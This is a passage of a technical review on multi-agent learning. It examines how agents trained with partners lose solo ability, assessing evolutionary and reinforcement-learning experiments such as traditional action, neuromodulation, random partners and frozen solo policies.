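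Standard practice supports the claim about training. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2022 that simulators are generally built as if every agent works all the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, note that methods for training language models to cooperate rely on a fixed team. But developers can change this, as the drone experiments and expert dropout show.

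Partners can disappear during use. Lamenza and colleagues list flat batteries, bad weather, equipment faults and communication problems as causes, and Yuan and colleagues note that agents on a network may join or leave in the middle of a task. These examples don't show how often partners disappear. That frequency determines whether the benefits of solo ability outweigh its drawbacks, just as it determined when selection would discard a skill.

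The claim that team scores can hide the loss of the ability to act alone has the best support. Both button-pressing pairs finished the task in normal conditions, and the difference between them showed only after a crash. But this loss is easy to detect by running each agent alone, which takes far less effort than training it.

Agents that share a partner can all fail at once. Suppose 100 robots each rely on a partner that is unavailable 1% of the time. If each robot has its own partner and the failures are independent, about one robot will be stuck at any moment, and the chance that all 100 are stuck is practically zero. If they all rely on one central server, all 100 will be stuck 1% of the time. The average number of stuck robots is the same in both cases, but a hospital or warehouse could easily work around one idle robot and might have to close if all 100 stopped.

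The main objection is that dependence can be efficient. *Prochlorococcus* thrives without its own defence against hydrogen peroxide. Many kinds of microbe protect it, so losing any one of them does it little harm. Maintaining an unused skill also takes training time and sometimes lowers performance with a partner. If a partner fails once in 10,000 tasks and each failure does little damage, it makes sense to accept the failures.

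This objection refutes the view that every agent should be able to work alone, but it does not justify leaving solo ability unmeasured. An engineer has to know what would happen without the partner to judge whether dependence is acceptable. Working in a team also does not always bring a benefit that could justify dependence. *TeamBench* (2026), a set of tests for teams of language-model agents, subtracts the score of an agent working alone from the score of the full team. On average, the team scored higher on tasks such as software testing and following policies, but lower on others, including responding to incidents and working with several programming languages.

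### When a backup partner is the better answer

A backup partner is the obvious choice when no single agent can do the job. Yuan and colleagues describe a task with interdependent parts in which a lone language-model agent succeeded 3% of the time and two agents succeeded 27% of the time. They also let agents consult a more powerful model that could see everything but could not act. With unlimited consultation, two agents succeeded 63% of the time, while a lone agent with the same access still did worse than two agents with no adviser. The lone agent struggled mostly because the task needed a second agent to act, which more solo training would not have provided.

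The same applies when a partner has information or equipment that the agent cannot have. In *TeamBench*, the categories where teams outperformed lone agents had written specifications with rules that the agent doing the work could not have inferred.

When an agent could in principle work alone, the choice between doing so and getting a new partner depends on its cross-play scores. Among the warehouse robots, A3 should get a backup partner, since it scores 85 with strangers and 10 alone. A1 should carry on alone, since a stranger would cut its score from 80 to about 25. A2 needs another copy of B2. Software partners are easy to copy exactly, and an exact copy has all the habits the agent learned to rely on. It also has the same bugs, so if B2 crashed on an unusual order, its copy will probably crash on that order too.

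A backup can be much less useful than it appears if it fails for the same reasons as the partner it replaces. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each one's downtime comes from power cuts that affect both, both will be unavailable about 0.5% of the time, and the backup will cover only about half of the partner's downtime.

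The ability to act alone is most valuable when an agent loses contact with every possible partner at once, or has no time to wait for another. A drone that flies out of radio range cannot use even a reliable backup partner at its base. It needs to be able to land safely on its own, even if it doesn't have to finish the mission.

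## Stabilising evolution, switching behaviour and varying partners

An agent that cannot detect its partner might still cope better if evolution were steadier, if its network could switch between behaviours, or if it met a wider range of partners. Barnes and various colleagues tested all three ideas on river-crossing agents, mostly measuring how often agents reached their goal and how much their scores fluctuated. Both measures can improve while agents lose the ability to cross alone.

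### Copying the typical network

In ordinary river-crossing evolution, a slightly mutated offspring of the best two networks replaces the worst of three. Barnes and colleagues added a rule they call traditional action, after the sociologist Max Weber's term for acting out of habit or custom. In 10% of replacements, the new network instead receives the population's median value for every weight. They wanted to preserve established behaviour when a partner disrupted it. Lower rates had little effect, and rates of 20% or 30% left the networks too similar to explore new behaviour.

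This is a weak kind of memory, because the median describes only the current 25 networks. While most of them can build bridges, the median helps keep building common. Once most have stopped, the typical network probably doesn't build, and traditional action spreads that network's behaviour instead. The median can also differ from every network it came from. If three networks each build through a different connection, with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their median is (0, 0, 0), which cannot build. Closely related networks seldom differ this much, though.

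Barnes and colleagues judged the method mainly by volatility, how much the best score in a population changes over the generations. They measured the standard deviation of that score, the total size of its changes, and how many times it changed. None of these measures distinguishes a gain from a loss, as two invented score histories show.

| Best score over five generations | Standard deviation | Total change | Number of changes |
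|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1 |

The agent in the top row used a partner's bridge once and then went back to building. The other agent permanently stopped crossing, yet it is less volatile on all three measures. Similarly, in the real solo runs, the median population changed its best score only once, by 0.5, because it learned to collect the near Resource but never learned to cross.

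The main comparison used the same 100 random starting populations with and without traditional action. The table gives the average volatility of agents that evolved with a partner. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if traditional action had no effect. A one-sided test checks only for a reduction in volatility.

| Measure | Ordinary evolution | Traditional action | Two-sided p | One-sided p |
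|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Total change | 38.3 | 27.2 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| Number of changes | 150 | 64 | 0.098 | 0.049 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the standard deviation fell significantly, the number of changes fell significantly only in the one-sided test, and the total change did not fall significantly. Testing three measures also makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to about 0.017, which none of the measures meets.

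Final scores hardly changed, averaging 0.676 with ordinary evolution and 0.669 with traditional action. The published averages and spreads are enough to work out how many agents ended with each score, assuming that every agent that failed to cross scored 0.5. The table also includes random immigrants, an older technique that Barnes and colleagues tested for contrast, which replaces the losing network with a random one 10% of the time.

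| Outcome in 100 runs | Ordinary evolution | Traditional action | Random immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved alone and crossed | 23 | 17 | 100 |
| Evolved with a partner, placed two Stones and crossed | 23 | 20 | 42 |
| Evolved with a partner, placed one Stone and crossed | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Evolved with a partner, placed none and crossed | 22 | 25 | 54 |
| Evolved with a partner and did not cross | 50 | 54 | 0 |

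Traditional action therefore produced no more builders and no fewer exploiters. It also did not reliably prevent exploitation in the 30 pairs that had learned to build before they met. Barnes and colleagues describe five of these pairs individually, and in three of them one agent came to exploit the other with or without traditional action. They report that in the remaining pairs, agents that became exploiters under ordinary evolution also did so with traditional action.

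Traditional action was most successful with the pair B and F. B's period of low scores became much shorter, and both agents ended at 0.9, each placing one Stone. This was a better joint result than before, when B exploited F. But F had previously finished as a proven builder, and now neither agent was building a whole bridge. If either agent lost its partner and went on placing one Stone, it would score 0.4. For the pair J and C, traditional action was followed by about 100,000 generations in which neither agent crossed, which had not happened without it.

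Random immigrants had a much larger effect. All 100 populations that evolved alone learned to cross, probably because the newcomers kept adding variety to populations that would otherwise have settled for the near Resource. With partners, 42 agents built whole bridges, nearly twice as many as under ordinary evolution. However, the other 58 came from starting populations that had all learned to build when they evolved alone. Barnes and colleagues did not test those 58 agents alone, but if they couldn't build, meeting a partner early stopped more than half the agents from learning to.

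The random immigrants also made evolution far more volatile, raising the average number of changes in paired agents from 150 to 4,556. Barnes and colleagues prefer traditional action because it reduced volatility without lowering scores. Random immigrants look more promising for solo ability, though they help populations discover how to build without specifically helping them retain that ability.

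### Gates inside the network

In neuromodulation, the brain uses chemical signals to strengthen or weaken the activity of nerve cells. The artificial version tested at the river is much simpler, with each hidden neuron either ordinary or modulatory. A modulatory neuron adds up its inputs and behaves like an ordinary one if the total is zero or more. If the total is negative, it sends zero along all its outgoing connections. This lets the network behave differently in different situations without changing its weights.

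Suppose a neuron that makes the agent avoid water receives +1 when the agent is on grass and −2 when it is carrying a Stone. While the agent is on grass with empty hands, the total is +1 and it keeps away from the river. When it picks up a Stone, the total becomes −1 and the gate shuts, so other neurons can steer the agent towards the water.

Barnes, Ekart and colleagues first reported in *Coevolutionary learning of neuromodulated controllers for multi-stage and gamified tasks* (2020) that gating helped river-crossing agents both alone and with a partner. In the fuller study of 2021, Barnes and colleagues used networks with 18 hidden neurons instead of four. All the neurons began as ordinary, and each offspring had a 15% chance of having one neuron switch type, so evolution determined where the gates went. The researchers also built an easier version of the task, in which the river blocks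 agents but cannot drown them.

| Condition | Reached the goal without gating | Reached the goal with gating |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, safe river | 40% | 85% |
| Alone, deadly river | 37% | 77% |
| With a partner, safe river | 61% | 97% |
| With a partner, deadly river | 68% | 94% |
| Alone, then with a partner, deadly river | 73% | 99% |

Gating clearly helps agents learn the task. It may not have a particular benefit for agents with partners, because the gain on the deadly river was larger for agents alone (40 points) than for agents with a partner (26 points). The gates may have made the networks more capable in general, since rectifiers, a standard component of modern neural networks, also block negative signals.

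The bottom row of the table comes closest to a test for solo loss. These agents evolved alone for 500,000 generations and then with a partner for another 500,000. At the end, 47% of the gated agents placed both Stones themselves, 2% placed one, and 50% crossed on a bridge their partner had built. In separate solo runs of the same length as the first stage, 77% learned to cross. If the first stage went equally well here, about 23 in every 100 agents had not learned to build before they met their partners. At least 27 of the 50 that crossed on a partner's bridge must then have learned to build and later stopped.

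Some of those 27 may still have been able to build alone. The gates would allow this if something in the agent's surroundings switched building off while a partner was active. But these networks have the same six inputs as before, and none of them directly indicates a partner. Barnes and colleagues did not test the agents alone after pairing, and they left partners that come and go to future work.

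Gating also protects a skill only during an agent's lifetime. Over many generations, mutation can still erode a bridge-building circuit that stays shut off.

The scores of gated agents fluctuated more. On the deadly river, gating raised the average number of changes in the best score from 174 to 373 in agents that evolved with a partner, and from 321 to 1,130 in those that first evolved alone. Some of this increase comes from success, since the best score has few ways to change in a population that never learns to cross.

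### Random partners and solo runs

Barnes then varied the partners. Populations started from random weights and evolved for 500,000 generations on the deadly river, some with a coevolved partner and others with a new random partner in every generation. Barnes ran each experiment 100 times with gating and 100 times without.

When every run included a partner, random partners slightly reduced success, from 68% to 60% without gating and from 94% to 86% with it. They changed the agents' final behaviour much more. Among gated agents, the share that placed exactly one Stone and crossed rose from 0% to 59%, while the share that exploited fell from 50% to 24%. Barnes concludes that variable partners favour unintentional cooperation.

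The design weakens that conclusion. To keep the repetitions comparable, Barnes gave all 100 populations the same random partner in any given generation, so the final figures describe 100 agents paired with a single partner. If that partner tended to drop a Stone in the river, any competent builder would sense a half-built bridge, add one Stone and score 0.9. A different partner in the last generation might have produced a very different split. The experiment also had no solo runs, so it can't show how random partners by themselves affect solo ability.

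Two further experiments do measure solo ability. In one, each agent had a solo run and a run with a partner in every generation. In the other, each agent had two solo runs and two runs with different partners. An agent's fitness was the sum of its scores. The table gives the percentage of agents that crossed at the end of evolution, with two figures where two runs of the same kind had different results.

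| Runs per generation | Partner | Gating | Crossed alone | Crossed with a partner | Crossed in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Coevolved | No | 37 | 65 | 37 |
| 2 | Coevolved | Yes | 66 | 96 | 66 |
| 2 | Random | No | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | Random | Yes | 77 | 67 | 67 |
| 4 | Coevolved | No | 26 | 62, 57 | 26 |
| 4 | Coevolved | Yes | 66 | 92, 96 | 66 |
| 4 | Random | No | 31, 32 | 31, 34 | 27 |
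| 4 | Random | Yes | 86, 85 | 80, 86 | 79 |

With a coevolved partner and two runs per generation, one solo and one shared, 30% of the gated agents crossed only when the partner was there. Exactly 30% also scored 1.0 in the shared run without placing any Stones, and these are almost certainly the same agents. This is direct evidence, missing from the earlier experiments, that exploiters failed alone even though their population faced a solo run in every generation.

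Solo practice did not prevent this because exploiting a partner still scored higher than always building. An agent that builds in both runs scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while one that stays safely on its bank when alone and uses its partner's bridge otherwise scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. With a reliable partner, selection should favour exploiters unless agents spend more than 60% of their runs alone, and here they spent half. The best strategy, building alone and exploiting a partner, would have scored 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. Judging by the matching percentages, no agent with a coevolved partner evolved this strategy in the two-run experiment, even with gating.

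Adding one solo run per generation still helped gated agents with a coevolved partner. It raised the share that placed both Stones beside the partner from 44% to 66% and lowered the share of exploiters from 50% to 30%. Mixing solo and social training similarly helped reinforcement learners in Goal Cycle. A larger share of solo runs might have removed the remaining exploiters, but Barnes did not test one.

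Random partners changed the result because an agent could not rely on them to build. In the two-run experiment, every gated agent that crossed with a random partner also crossed alone. Most placed two Stones alone and only one with the partner, so they could adjust to the help without depending on it. Most of the successful agents without gating did the same, and the half-built-bridge input is enough to explain this behaviour.

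The earlier solo runs provide a rough control for how much solo ability agents fail to gain when they evolve with partners. After the same number of generations alone, 37% of agents without gating and 77% of agents with gating could cross. In the two-run experiment, ungated agents with coevolved partners matched the control, but gated agents with coevolved partners fell 11 points short. Gated agents with random partners matched the control exactly in that experiment and beat it by 8 or 9 points in the four-run experiment. In groups of 100, differences of about ten points could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap of about 20 points in the four-run experiment between gated agents with random partners and those with coevolved partners.

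All these agents began with random weights, so the experiments show which conditions let an agent acquire solo ability alongside a partner, but not whether random partners would protect a skill it already had. The best results also depended on combining gating, solo runs and random partners. Without gating, only about a third of agents learned to cross alone, and random partners roughly halved success in shared runs.

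The most volatile training conditions, those with random partners, produced the agents that were best at crossing alone, so volatility is a particularly poor guide to that ability here. With one shared run per generation and no gating, random partners raised the average total change in the best score from 41 to about 12,000. Much of that increase must come from the partners themselves, since an unchanged network can succeed beside one partner and fail beside the next. Gating lowered the total to about 9,100 with random partners but raised it with coevolved ones.

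### Keeping a frozen solo policy

Another approach is to save a solo policy before team training and keep it fixed during that training. In *From Solo to Symphony*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with a system called SoCo, although their aim was to speed up team training. They first train a network to imitate recordings of an agent working alone, then freeze the network's weights and give every team member a copy.

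During team training, each agent learns two additional parts. A selector deals with situations that suggest several solo actions. An agent that has learned to travel to one landmark, for example, may now see five, and the selector chooses which to treat as its target. An editor then adjusts the chosen action:

final action = clip(solo action + L × tanh(c/L))

Here c is the correction the editor proposes, L limits its size, and "clip" keeps the result within the allowed range. If L is zero, the editor does nothing.

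Freezing protects the solo policy's weights but not necessarily the agent's behaviour. Actions in these tasks range from −1 to 1, and Wang and colleagues set L between 1.9 and 3.15 in every task except the landmark task, where it was zero. With L that large, the editor could reverse almost any solo action. If it stayed on after the teammates left, it might keep making corrections that only made sense with them. Switching off both added parts restores the original policy exactly, so solo loss should be zero on the task that policy learned.

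Wang and colleagues tested SoCo on nine team tasks, with three training runs for each. With five agents covering five landmarks, it scored over 20% higher than either of the standard methods it was built on. With three linked running robots, it improved the final score of one of those methods by 84%. When three agents controlled a swimming worm, SoCo reached a given score after about 1.0 million steps instead of 1.6 million. These counts exclude the solo stage, which included a million recorded steps plus the training of the agent that produced them, though three versions of the worm task shared the same recordings.

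These are all team scores. Wang and colleagues report solo scores only for the agents that supplied the recordings, before team training began. The tests show that solo skill can help a team learn, but they do not measure how well a team member performs alone after team training, with the added parts on or off.

A solo test would also need a suitable task. The solo version of the running robot has twice the mass of a team member and no elastic links to other robots. In the worm task, each agent controls two joints of a single body, so removing its partners would leave the rest of the worm limp. In either case, restoring the frozen policy might not produce a competent agent.

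A frozen policy also stops improving, so it forgoes all the solo ability that a control gains in the meantime by practising alone. For the hypothetical warehouse robot, reverting to a frozen copy would lower its solo score from 45 back to 30, while its control scores 70. A saved copy is therefore most useful as a fallback for agents whose solo ability has fallen. The system must also be able to detect that the partner has gone before it can switch.

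| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Was solo ability measured directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional action | Steadier scores, on weak evidence | Gives up one ordinary offspring in ten and does not reliably stop exploitation | Only in agents that never had a partner |
| Random immigrants | Variety, which helps populations discover how to build | Much more volatile evolution | Only in agents that never had a partner |
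| Neuromodulation | Existing weights while behaviour changes within a lifetime | More volatility with coevolved partners | In solo runs, but not after agents moved from solo to paired evolution |
| Random partners without solo runs | Possibly the ability to cope with unreliable help | Slightly fewer successes and much more volatility | No |
| Solo runs with a coevolved partner | Solo ability in many agents, though exploitation can still pay | Extra runs | Yes |
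| Solo runs with random partners and gating | Solo ability in most agents | Extra runs and much more volatility | Yes, in agents that started without the skill |
| Frozen solo policy, as in SoCo | The original policy, by design | Solo training data, no further solo improvement, and a way to detect when to switch | No |
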